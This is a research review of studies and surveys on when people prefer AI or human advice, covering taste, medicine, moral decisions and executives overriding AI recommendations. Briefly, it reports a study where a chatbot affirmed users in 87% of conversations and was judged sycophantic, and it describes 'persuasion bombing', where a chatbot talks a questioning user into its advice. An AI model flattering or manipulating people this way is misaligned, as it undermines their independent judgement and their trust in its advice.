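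The two explanations make different predictions about practical products. If people think AI is more competent than humans at judging these products, they should prefer its advice. If the only difference is that a human adviser's feelings are easier to imagine, they should have no preference. The property and notebook experiments favour the first explanation, and the laptop experiment favours the second. Both could be partly right, because beliefs about competence and an inability to imagine an AI's feelings would each lead people to prefer human advice on pleasurable products.

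The explanations also lead to different remedies. Wien and Peluso's results suggest giving the AI human features. Longoni and Cian prefer to involve an actual human, because they think obvious attempts to humanise an AI can seem creepy or misleading. Park and Son's first experiment gives some support to that worry. People found the AI recommender a more unusual service than a travel expert, and those who found the service more unusual also found it eerier and liked the advert less. Even so, Park and Son side with Wien and Peluso on the remedy, suggesting a familiar face or name.

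### Has conversation changed things?

In the property, cake and laptop experiments, the AI was mainly a label on a recommendation, and participants couldn't ask it to explain itself. Today people can talk to a chatbot at length. Wien and Peluso warned in 2021 that beliefs about AI's weaknesses might soon be outdated as people got used to its advice on restaurants and films. Cian also told Raconteur that he expected views to change as people encountered more AI that works well. The Russian poll in which entertainment and clothing were the AI recommendations people trusted most could be a sign of this change, but it didn't compare AI with a human adviser.

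*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, with the columnist's advice on dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. The 187 judges included ordinary people, business students, and a panel of scholars and clergy. They rated the two sources as about equally useful, and when they had to choose, 57% preferred the AI's advice. If people think AI is logical but bad at nuance, we would expect them to prefer human advice on ethics. But this result may not apply to pleasurable products, because readers can judge the reasoning in written ethical advice directly, while they can't taste a wine by reading a recommendation.

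*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked participants to divide a sum of money between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some first discussed the decision with a large language model, some with a human adviser, and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a human and £30.4 with no advice.

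Participants may have preferred the AI more because it gave them attention and reassurance than because they believed it was more competent. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 from the human advisers, and affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of cases, compared with 47%. Participants also judged the AI more sycophantic.

Neither team compared practical goals with pleasurable ones, so neither tested the word-of-machine effect. But their results make it less safe to assume that people will want a human adviser whenever a decision is personal. Researchers could easily test the effect directly by repeating the property experiment with a chatbot and a human realtor, and letting participants talk to both before choosing.

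### Is AI actually worse at matters of taste?

The word-of-machine effect concerns what people believe about competence, so it does not show that AI gives worse advice about wine or scarves. In Darden School of Business' *Word of Mouth vs. Word of Machine*, Longoni and Cian say that the belief "does not necessarily correspond to the reality." People may be as good as AI at judging practical qualities, and AI may be as good as people at judging sensory ones.

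Others have put it more strongly. The Darden press release calls the belief false, and Bowers writes that the research found AI to be just as good as humans at guiding emotional purchases. The experiments do not establish either claim, because the cakes were identical and so could not show which chocolatier was better. Longoni and Cian point out that AI selects flower arrangements for 1-800-Flowers and creates flavours for McCormick, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. These real-world examples show that companies find AI useful for matters of taste, but not that customers would enjoy a human's choices less. Mazzù and colleagues cite more relevant evidence, that algorithms have beaten people at predicting how funny someone will find a joke. To settle the question for products, researchers would need to measure how much people enjoy what each adviser recommends when they don't know who recommended it.

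Blind tests would still leave out how believing that an AI chose a product may affect a buyer's enjoyment of it. That belief doesn't make a coat less warm. But the people who ate the AI's cake reported that it tasted worse, and if their reports were accurate, the belief took away some of the pleasure they were eating it for.

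## What makes people accept AI advice in one kind of decision and refuse it in another?

People don't prefer AI for every practical decision. The word-of-machine experiments suggest that they prefer it for practical choices about flats and notebooks. A diagnosis is practical advice too, but the woman with the chatbot was less willing to change her blood-pressure drug than to buy the laptop. Researchers have proposed several other explanations for the difference.

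A woman who takes a chatbot's advice about a laptop but not about a drug may think the chatbot knows less about drugs than a doctor does. She may also see choosing a drug as a matter of judgement and choosing a laptop as a matter of fact. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) argued that people rely less on algorithms when a task seems subjective. She may fear that the chatbot will treat her as an average patient, the concern at the centre of *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). Or she may have more to lose from a bad drug than from a bad laptop. When the decision is a prison sentence, people may also feel that a machine should not make moral judgements.

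For many decisions, these explanations predict the same response. Advice on a marriage is subjective, personal and important, so when someone refuses it from an AI, we learn little about why. Decisions for which the explanations predict different responses are more useful. The last column of the table below shows what people tend to do, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) and MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, two articles about a large meta-analysis.

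| Decision | If stakes matter most | If objectivity matters most | If personalization matters most | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud | Refuse AI | Accept AI | Accept AI | Accept AI |
| Diagnosing skin cancer | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Recommending a film | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Only personalization correctly predicts all three examples. But the researchers picked them to illustrate a theory about personalization, so the match is weak evidence for it. The film example is also debatable, because entertainment did so well in the Russian poll. A fairer test would rate many decisions and then check whether the ratings predict people's preferences.

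### Capability and personalization

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the meta-analysis behind the MIT articles. The 163 studies they collected compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in 93 kinds of decision, and provided 442 effect sizes from 82,078 participants.

The Capability–Personalization Framework predicts that people will prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and they see no need for personalization. Otherwise, they will prefer a human.

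Coders rated each kind of decision on both points, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the decisions into four groups. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* describes the method for two extra ratings, of how analytical and how emotional each decision was. For these, thirteen coders independently scored all 93 decisions from 1 to 6, in random order, and the researchers averaged the scores.

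The researchers then averaged the effect sizes in each group, using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Positive values mean that people preferred AI. The average was 0.27 where AI seemed more capable and personalization seemed unnecessary, and −0.50 everywhere else. A randomly drawn rating of an AI would be higher than a randomly drawn rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first case, and lower about 64% of the time in the second. These preferences are moderate, and many people have the opposite one.

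The table below places six decisions in the four groups. The effect sizes are from the supplement and leave out eight extreme results.

| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable than a person** | *d* = 0.27: forecasting a product's sales; choosing a laptop | *d* = −0.43: diagnosing skin cancer; recommending a film |
| **AI seems less capable** | *d* = −0.47: running an experiment with human participants | *d* = −0.36: therapy |

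The MIT articles place sales forecasts, skin cancer, films and experiments in the framework. They report that people want a human therapist who can see what is unique about them, but they don't report how capable people think AI is at therapy, so its row is a guess. They don't mention laptops, but a laptop belongs in the top left cell if the buyer wants the most memory for her money and believes that software compares specifications well. If she wants a machine that fits her odd habits, it moves to the top right, and the framework predicts that she will ask a person. This matches Longoni and Cian's finding that people turned back to a human when they wanted a recommendation suited to their unique preferences.

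People can also classify the same task differently. As MIT Sloan points out, a recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal work that AI does better, while applicants see it as very personal.

The framework predicts that a patient who thinks AI is worse than a dermatologist at skin diagnosis, and then reads good evidence that it is better, will still prefer the dermatologist. She moves from the bottom right cell to the top right, but her preference stays the same. A simpler theory, in which people just pick the more accurate adviser, would predict that she switches to AI. The framework may explain why most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll still wanted a human to read a scan alongside a more accurate AI.

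The effect sizes in the three negative cells are similar, which fits the idea that one failed condition is enough to put people off AI advice. But the ranking of those cells isn't stable. Splitting the decisions at the median ratings instead lowered the bottom left cell to −0.70, below the cell where both conditions fail (−0.40). If people weighed both conditions, we might expect the reverse. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so this may be noise.

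The main result held up better. The top left cell stayed positive with the median split (0.20) and when the researchers kept only the better-designed studies (0.23), and the other three cells stayed negative both times. But individual studies vary a lot. By the supplement's estimate, 80% of new studies in the top left cell would have a *d* between −0.14 and 0.67, so people would prefer the human in perhaps one in five.

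A more basic worry is that the coders rated how capable AI seemed, but the participants in the original studies made the choices. Asking a coder whether AI is better than a person at some task is much like asking which the coder would choose, so some of the match between ratings and preferences may show only that coders and participants share the same attitudes. The coders also rated decisions from studies up to two decades old, and AI's reputation has changed since then.

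Publication may have distorted the averages too. For decisions like the skin diagnosis, published studies found less aversion than unpublished ones, by about 0.8. For decisions where both conditions failed, published studies found more aversion, by about the same amount. It's hard to think of one reason for both differences.

### Objectivity and emotion

People slightly preferred humans to AI (−0.20) for decisions that are analytical and impersonal, which suggests that "more capable" is not just another way to say "objective". This result comes from a fairly direct test in the supplement, where Qin and colleagues replaced the capability ratings with ratings of how much logical reasoning each decision involved. If objectivity were what mattered, people should have preferred AI for these decisions.

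The researchers also tested emotion in place of personalization. Where AI seemed capable, *d* was 0.07 for unemotional decisions and 0.18 for emotional ones, neither clearly different from zero. Emotion alone doesn't seem to put people off an AI they consider capable, but a need for personalization does.

A second meta-analysis reached a similar result on objectivity. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a mild preference for humans overall, with an average *d* of −0.21. It was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance. How well the AI performed mattered much more. The *d* was −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when they were equal, and −0.11 when the AI was better, though only 165 of the 440 effect sizes came with information about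 performance.

Objectivity may still matter indirectly, by changing how well people expect an AI to perform. The best evidence comes from seven preregistered experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026). Participants watched another person and a machine do the same task and guessed how confident each was in each choice. In the first experiment, the task was to find a faint striped pattern in one of two noisy images. The person's and the robot's choices and response times came from the same source, so they performed equally well. Even so, the 113 participants put the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. They also rated the robot as more competent and more trustworthy.

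The gap remained when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and removed its picture. It shrank to four points, 63 against 59, when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population. In another experiment, participants made a choice, saw advice, and could then change it. When the advice differed from their choice, the odds that they would switch were about four times as high if the advice came from the algorithm. Participants therefore relied on the algorithm as well as trusting it, although they had little to lose.

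The researchers then changed the task to naming the emotion on a face. Among the 60 participants, the machine's advantage in confidence, competence and trustworthiness disappeared but did not reverse.

The last experiment suggests that beliefs about accuracy underlie this apparent effect of objectivity. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In the next phase both were right 65% of the time, but participants still thought the previously better algorithm was more confident, by about four points, and more trustworthy. Both advisers were algorithms doing the same objective task, so only participants' beliefs about accuracy can explain the difference. People probably expect machines to be good at finding patterns and only average at reading faces, and trust them accordingly. The lay belief about AI and taste that Longoni and Cian describe is of the same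 kind.

### Is medicine special?

People might want personalization partly because they fear AI will overlook their uniqueness, and Lu told MIT that this fear explains why patients want a human doctor. Zehnle and colleagues found about the same aversion to AI in healthcare (−0.19) as in entertainment and lifestyle (−0.18), and slightly more in investing and finance (−0.26), even though this fear should matter most in medicine.

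Zehnle and colleagues also compared AI that recognised people as individuals with AI that didn't. Aversion was smaller when the AI did (−0.13 against −0.24), as the uniqueness explanation predicts, but the difference was not significant. This is compatible with the findings of Qin and colleagues, who studied whether a decision needs personalization rather than whether a particular AI offers it. Together, the results suggest that people avoid AI when a decision feels personal, and that describing the AI as attentive to individuals may not make them more willing to use it.

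Medicine may rank so low in the surveys because a patient's alternative to AI is a doctor, while a shopper's may be a stranger's review. Zehnle and colleagues found a *d* of −0.27 when experiments compared AI with an expert, and 0.01 when they compared it with an ordinary person. Most experiments compare AI with an expert whatever the subject, which would remove this difference between medicine and shopping. The surveys mostly ask about AI alone, so respondents supply their own comparison.

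The same result helps explain the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, since the human advisers in their studies were not experts. It also fits the experiment by Mazzù and colleagues in which the AI lost its lead when they introduced a "super expert."

### Stakes

Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less trust in AI for decisions with serious consequences (−0.28) than for the rest (−0.17), but the difference could be chance. This is only weak evidence that stakes explain why people accept AI advice in some decisions and refuse it in others.

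Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, report an experiment at the University of Siena that gives more reason to doubt the stakes explanation. They asked 280 Italians to imagine using AI for insurance, medicine and intimate relationships. In each area, one AI made recommendations and another generated content, and participants rated their trust in each from 1 to 7. Trust was highest for insurance, lower for medicine and lowest for relationships, as the researchers had predicted when they registered the study in advance.

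Most people would say that a medical error is more dangerous than bad advice about a partner. The stakes explanation therefore predicts the least trust in AI for medical decisions, while the personalization explanation predicts the least for relationship decisions. The result favours personalization, but the experiment can't rule out that people just think AI knows nothing about love, which would be a belief about its capability.

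Guidi and colleagues found that, on relationships, participants trusted AI that generated content less than AI that made recommendations. In medicine, there was no difference. The researchers had also expected the hype about generative AI to make people trust it more. Before rating their trust, participants read a history of AI, a technical description of it, or a recipe for tiramisu. Which text they read made almost no difference, so a few paragraphs about how AI works are unlikely to change many people's trust in it.

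Stakes may also affect who trusts AI. For *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,921 people in 20 countries about low-stakes uses of algorithms and high-stakes ones, such as hiring and criminal justice. People with higher statistical literacy, the ability to understand and question statistical results, trusted algorithms more than others did for familiar low-stakes uses, but less for high-stakes uses. Explaining the algorithm had no apparent effect in either case.

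This result counts against the idea that people distrust AI because they don't understand it, and so do two others. Guidi and colleagues found that people with more awareness of AI trusted it slightly less, after controlling for general attitudes to AI. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries where more people have degrees and use the internet. All three results are correlations, and the last one compares countries, so none of them shows that learning about AI makes a person warier.

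### Moral decisions

Aversion is strongest in some areas where decisions affect people's rights or safety. Zehnle and colleagues found a *d* of −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.40 in social welfare, compared with −0.12 in business operations and management. Transport had a *d* of −0.80, but that figure is based on only seven effect sizes.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, suggest several reasons why moral decisions might be different. People think machines lack empathy, which many consider essential to moral judgement. According to work they cite by Dietvorst and Bartels, people also believe that an AI weighs only consequences, and those who think some acts are wrong whatever the result object to this.

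*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* reports an experiment that fits the point about empathy. About 600 people rated their trust in a human judge at 6.64 on average and in an algorithmic judge at 5.71, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They trusted the algorithm even less when the case was emotionally complicated, but not when it was technically complicated, so they don't seem to have doubted that an algorithm could handle difficult law.

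The evidence on policing is messier. Hobson and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, gave each of 642 people a description of one police decision, made either by a human or with an algorithm. On average, people trusted decisions made with an algorithm less, by about 0.31 on a standardised scale. The gap was 0.60 for decisions about an area but only 0.02 for decisions about an individual. The moral and personalization explanations would both lead us to expect the opposite, because a decision about one person seems more personal and more morally sensitive than a decision about an area. People also trusted decisions that turned out well more than those that turned out badly, by 0.46, so the outcome affected trust more than whether an algorithm was used.

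These studies, like the polls on hiring and parole, are about AI making decisions rather than giving advice. When GPT-4 only gave ethical advice, readers in Meincke and colleagues' study valued it about as highly as a columnist's. People may therefore care less about whether a question is moral than about who decides it, and may be happy for an AI to help them think about a moral question but not to decide it for them.

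Results about how much the AI does on its own support this reading. Zehnle and colleagues found a *d* of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, one of the clearest differences in their data. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance depended on whether the AI gives advice or carries out the task itself. They had expected people to accept an AI that acts on its own less readily because it reduces their sense of control. Similarly, far more people in the shopping polls would let AI shortlist products than buy them. But the woman with the chatbot kept the final say over both the laptop and the drug, so autonomy can't explain why she treated them differently.

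### Does the pattern last?

Aversion seems to be fading. The table shows how the average *d* in Zehnle and colleagues' data changed with publication date, overall and for three kinds of response.

| Published | Overall | Judgements, such as how competent the AI is | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no data |
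| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the most recent period, people judged AI to be as competent as humans, but they still liked it a little less and were a little less inclined to use it. So the belief that AI is incapable has faded fastest. If the capability and personalization framework is right, the remaining aversion should appear mostly in personal decisions, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

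The trend may not mean that people changed their minds. Each period contains different experiments, and if researchers have moved from studying judges and robots to studying shopping assistants, the average would rise even if attitudes stayed the same. The early figures are also based on only 14 effect sizes from before 2010. And although the meta-analysis came out in 2025, its newest studies date from 2023. Researchers must have collected the data for most of these before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so they are limited evidence about people who now talk to a chatbot every day.

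Li and colleagues pooled 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and also found a "small, decreasing reluctance" to accept AI. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the meta-analyses probably share many experiments.

Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body, but in Zehnle and colleagues' data, robots provoked the strongest aversion of any type of AI (−0.83). Only 13 of Zehnle and colleagues' effect sizes involved robots, so a few unpopular robots could have produced that figure.

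Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, which would mean that artificial experiments have produced part of it. The comparisons in their online results support this only modestly, and any of the differences could be due to chance. Aversion was smaller when participants had a real incentive to choose well (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), but slightly larger in field studies (−0.25 against −0.21) and when people saw something richer than text (−0.26 against −0.20).

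Research published in 2026 gives mixed results on whether people trust AI more than humans. Colombatto and Fleming's participants trusted a machine more than a person for the same answers, but other experiments have found the reverse. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged the reasoning in comments labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. Average trust was 3.69 for the human label and 2.93 for the AI label. Comments with no label scored 2.83, which suggests that the human label raised trust while the AI label made little difference.

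*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews other studies in which the AI label did make people's judgments less favorable. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, people trusted others less when those people disclosed that they had used AI. In another study, 565 people rated the same paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they believed an AI had made them.

The type of task probably explains much of this. Colombatto and Fleming's tasks had right answers that an accurate machine could find. An online comment or a painting partly expresses what a person thinks or feels, so people may care that a person made it, however good it is. Decisions differ in the same way when someone asks an AI which country has more people or whether to leave a job.

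Experiments of this kind are also getting harder to run, because many people no longer believe the labels. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), researchers told 50 people who were learning to code that their feedback came from a human teaching assistant, and 23 didn't believe it. Most of those told that it came from an AI believed it. If nearly half of a "human" group thinks it is dealing with a machine, comparing it with the "AI" group will understate any real difference in how people respond to humans and AI.

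## What do executives do when AI advice contradicts them?

An executive who buys a company or pulls out of a country has to answer to a board, and often to shareholders, staff and regulators, whereas the woman who kept her old blood-pressure drug had to answer to almost nobody. Many surveys cover whether executives trust AI, but very few cover what they do when its advice contradicts them.

The most direct evidence is in Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026). The institute, which belongs to a consultancy, surveyed 500 senior executives in August and September 2025. They included 100 chief executives, and all worked for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue or budget. The survey covered only strategic decisions, such as mergers, major investments and entering a market. These are the ways the executives said they tend to respond when AI contradicts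 their judgement:

- share their reasoning with the AI, find out the basis for its recommendation and work towards a better decision: 39%
- discuss the recommendation with their team and decide jointly: 27%
- use AI to re-run the analysis or produce a new recommendation: 17%
- override the recommendation: 16%
- follow the recommendation: 1%

The share of executives who end up doing what the AI recommended could be anywhere between 1% and 84%, because 83% described a procedure without saying how it ends. An executive who argues with the AI belongs to the 39% whether they then do what it first suggested or ignore it.

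Capgemini Research Institute adds the 39% to the 17%, calls the total "collaborating with AI", and concludes that executives treat AI as they would a human decision-maker. That conclusion is generous, because the report gives no figures on how the same people respond when a colleague contradicts them. Re-running the analysis can be a sensible check if the executive suspects a bad input, but it can also be a way to keep asking until the answer changes. The report also mentions the opposite danger, which Harvard researchers call "persuasion bombing". This happens when a user questions a chatbot to check its advice and the chatbot's replies persuade her instead.

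The question was partly hypothetical for many respondents, because only 17% actively used AI in strategic decisions and another 42% used it selectively. Most of the rest were experimenting with it, including 41% of the chief executives.

The report mentions one company, the American investment firm General Atlantic, where disagreements come up regularly. The firm has given an AI called Ada a non-voting place on its five-person investing committee, and Ada agrees with the team 80–90% of the time. A record of what the committee did when Ada disagreed, and how those investments turned out, would be far more informative than asking executives what they tend to do.

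### Which executives trust AI, and what worries them

Nearly half of the executives (48%) reported above-average trust in AI for executive decisions, and 23% reported below-average trust or less. The institute defined trust as confidence that AI can perform tasks accurately and consistently, which is narrower than a willingness to act on its advice. Trust varied by job:

| Role | Above-average trust or higher |
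|---|---|
| Strategy | 60% |
| Human resources | 59% |
| Technology | 52% |
| Sales | 49% |
| Marketing | 45% |
| Finance, operations, chief executive | 41% each |

Technology chiefs, who presumably know the most about AI, are in the middle of the table. Chief executives and finance chiefs may be at the bottom because they answer personally for the company's results, while strategy chiefs mostly advise. But the 400 respondents who weren't chief executives were spread over 11 roles, or about 36 people per role, and the sampling error for a group of that size is about 16 points either way.

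When the institute asked about concerns, 71% chose exposure to legal and security risks and 69% chose difficulty explaining decisions that AI had influenced. Only 30% chose making wrong decisions because of AI. Executives seem to worry more about defending a decision than about getting it wrong.

However, when the same survey asked executives to rank the top three risks of using AI for strategic decisions, the order was nearly the reverse. Errors of judgement caused by poor, biased or invented output came first at 53%, while legal or regulatory repercussions got 13%. Perhaps most executives worry about legal repercussions but few consider them the biggest problem. Difficulty justifying a recommendation ranked fairly high on both lists (69% and 38%), so it is the more dependable finding.

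Only 1% of the executives thought AI could make certain strategic decisions on its own within three years. But 29% said AI's main role was to extend or challenge their strategic thinking, and 78% expected this to be its main role within three years.

### Keeping a person in the loop

Other surveys also find that leaders want to check what AI recommends. Dataiku, an AI software company, commissioned a Harris Poll survey of 900 chief executives worldwide for its *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026). According to Dataiku, only 4% never ask anyone to justify an AI recommendation. For business-critical decisions, 51% keep humans in the loop and 34% have AI recommend and humans approve, though the difference between those two answers isn't obvious.

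Of the chief executives surveyed, 83% believed that an AI agent (a system that can both answer questions and carry out tasks) could give advice at least as good as a board member's, down from 94% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who believed that AI could write a better strategic plan than an executive fell from 89% to 76%.

The software company SAS and the research firm IDC surveyed 2,699 people in 28 countries who know about or influence their organisation's AI projects. Business Standard's *As AI adoption scales in India, data quality and governance emerge*, a reprint of the SAS press release, reports trust of 76% for generative AI and 66% for agents. This matches the pattern among shoppers, who are happier for AI to suggest things than to do them.

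In the SAS survey, 97.2% of users overrode AI recommendations at least sometimes. That group could include people who reject one recommendation in 500 as well as people who reject half of them. Respondents most often cited an insufficient explanation as their reason, and Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that they cited it more than twice as often as wrong output. People apparently override some recommendations without any particular reason to think them mistaken.

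The leading reason varies by country, though. Gibson (2026), in *Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI*, reports that in South Africa it was inadequate context, at 35.1%. If a manager overrides an AI because its recommendation didn't account for last week's strike, a clearer explanation wouldn't fix the recommendation.

### Executives who trust AI over themselves

Other surveys seem to show executives deferring to AI. Peck (2026), *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports a survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company. In August 2026, Charter asked 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work whether they trust it more than their own judgement. About a third of executives (32.8%) and managers (34.8%) said yes, compared with 16.3% of employees who don't manage anyone.

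Batchelder (2026) reports in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that executives in the survey were also more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. More executives than workers said they always or usually fact-check AI output (81% against 71%), yet executives were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Using output they doubt is what the first section calls reliance without trust, as when someone puts on the recommended film because it's late.

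Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, offers several explanations. AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which are much of what leaders need, while workers deal with specifics, where its shortcomings are more apparent. Leaders are also under pressure to have quick answers and have less reason to fear losing their jobs over a mistake. The survey didn't test any of these explanations, but the first is plausible and would mean that executives and workers are judging AI on different tasks.

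A small UK survey of 200 owners and senior executives found even more deference. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 70% of leaders second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with AI recommendations, 62% use AI to make most of their decisions, 46% rely on it more than on colleagues' advice, and 27% use it for hiring and firing. CMOtech UK dates the survey to the second half of 2025, about when Capgemini Research Institute did its own.

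The closest counterpart to Capgemini's question comes from the software company SAP, which had 300 American executives surveyed in early 2025. Pipeline's *SAP Unveils Surprising C-Suite AI Research* reports that 44% would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned to make, and that 38% would trust AI to make business decisions for them. The survey's best-known figure is that 74% have more confidence in AI for advice than in family and friends, according to Pipeline, or than in colleagues or friends, according to Fortune (2025). The difference matters because an executive may trust AI over her family for business advice but still trust her finance chief over AI.

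Some companies let their AI act without routine review. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers for the consultancy Avanade. For each of five types of AI, more than half said their team's systems can act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes with no human approval. The figure was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents and 54% for generative tools. But 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Separately, 45% believed their staff use AI output without checking it.

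### How far the surveys can be reconciled

The biggest apparent conflict, between Capgemini's 1% and SAP's 44%, comes mostly from the different questions they asked. SAP asked whether executives *would* drop a planned decision because of AI. Capgemini asked how they tend to respond when AI contradicts them, and its options included several ways to think it over. An executive who discusses a disagreement with the AI and then changes her mind would be in SAP's 44% but not in Capgemini's 1%. Confluent's 70% is consistent with both, because an executive who second-guesses herself may well re-run the analysis or call a meeting. None of the three questions measures how often executives end up adopting the AI's view.

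The kind of decision explains more. The table shows how many respondents accepted AI acting without a person's decision, and it adds two surveys. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, reports a survey from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey of organisations that use autonomous agents.

| What AI would do | Share | Reported by |
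|---|---|---|
| Make certain strategic decisions within three years | 1% | Capgemini Research Institute |
| Run core business processes, with the company's full trust | 6% | Lichtenberg |
| Make business decisions on an executive's behalf | 38% | Pipeline |
| Change live software after automated checks alone, now or within a year | 56% | Plumb |
| Act within set rules, or finish a process, without routine review | 54–59% | Help Net Security |

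Acceptance rises as decisions become more routine and easier to reverse, but this trend is only suggestive because the respondents and wording also change from row to row. Chief executives seem to make the same distinction. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The 2026 CEO study* (2026), they expect AI's share of operational decisions to nearly double to 48% by 2030, which is compatible with Capgemini's 1% for strategic decisions.

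ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them* reports a survey that doesn't fit the others. The software company TeamViewer found that more than six in ten executives would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight, but only four in ten IT decision-makers agreed. The question as reported doesn't specify which decisions, so the executives may have been thinking of small ones. Survey figures can also change quickly. Plumb's 56% was 75% a month earlier, and because the drop was so steep, a change in who answered may be a likelier explanation than a change of mind.

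A third difficulty is that nearly all these figures are self-reported. Charter also covered research by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who found that 69% of senior executives use AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28% don't use it at all. It is hard to see how people who use AI so little could be handing most of their decisions to it, as 62% of the British leaders said they do. Deloitte's finding that 60% of executives regularly use AI in decisions is easier to reconcile with Bloom's, because someone who spends five minutes asking AI a question before each Monday meeting is using it regularly.

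Executives may also have reasons to exaggerate. *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy, New Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 74% of 300 American executives had projected more confidence in their company's AI strategy than they felt. If they do this with their boards, they may also do it with pollsters, and surveys that find high trust would then overstate it.

Finally, as with the shopping polls, most of the sponsors sell something that their results recommend. SAP sells business software that includes AI, and found that executives trust AI over themselves. Dataiku sells tools for governing AI, and concludes that chief executives need better governance. Confluent sells data streaming, and ITPro reports that 91% of its respondents would be more confident in AI that had real-time data. SAS found that organisations with "trustworthy AI practices" were 15 times as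 likely to report strong returns, 62% against 4%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms with trusted AI practices report stronger returns, study finds* (2026). The same respondents presumably reported both their practices and their returns, and a company that is already profiting from AI can more easily afford to govern it.

Bloom's research is not a vendor's survey, and it suggests that senior executives lean on AI less than most of these surveys imply.

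### Why want a veto over better advice?

In Dataiku's survey, 76% of chief executives believed that AI could write a better strategic plan than an executive, and 96% at least sometimes demanded a justification for its recommendations. If everyone answered both questions, at least 72% did both. The two answers can be consistent, because an executive who is accountable for a decision has reasons to keep control of it even when the advice is better than her own judgement.

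Suppose a chief executive must decide whether to open shops in a new country. On such questions she is wrong 30% of the time and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, so the company would do better to follow the AI. But she also has to face the board if the shops fail. If the decision was her own, she can say what she knew and why she chose as she did. Call the damage to her 1. If she followed a recommendation that she can't explain, the board will ask why she bet the company's money on it, and the damage is 2. Her expected damage is then:

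$$\text{own judgement: } 0.30 \times 1 = 0.30 \qquad \text{AI's advice: } 0.20 \times 2 = 0.40$$

She is better off following her own judgement, although the company will fail more often. In general, this happens when

$$\frac{\text{cost to her of a failure she can't explain}}{\text{cost to her of a failure she can explain}} > \frac{\text{her error rate}}{\text{the AI's error rate}}$$

Here the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5. These figures are invented, but the surveys give some reason to think the left side is above 1. In Capgemini's survey, 72% of the executives who preferred not to discuss their use of AI publicly cited the risk to their reputation if an AI-influenced decision went wrong.

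The inequality also helps explain the SAS finding that people override AI because its advice lacks an explanation, whether or not they think it is right. A good explanation lets the executive defend the decision, which brings the left side down towards 1, even though it doesn't make the AI more accurate. Studies by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues and by Guidi and colleagues found that explaining AI barely affected trust, but their participants weren't accountable to anyone, and the explanations were about AI in general rather than a specific recommendation.

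Executives also have better reasons to keep control than protecting themselves at the company's expense. An error rate of 20% is an average, and an executive may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the AI lacks. If a minister has told her in confidence that the country is about to restrict foreign shops, the AI's good record in other cases is irrelevant. A veto lets her follow the AI in most cases and overrule it in this one. It improves the company's decisions only if she uses it in the right cases, and whether people manage that is a separate question.

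A veto also keeps someone accountable. Shareholders can't dismiss or sue an AI, so they need a person who made the decision, and it would be unfair to blame someone who had no power to change it. Simon Rost, the chief marketing officer of GE Healthcare, told Capgemini that a human should make the final call: "This isn't about control – it's about accountability." In Avanade's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had already made it unclear who owns a decision.

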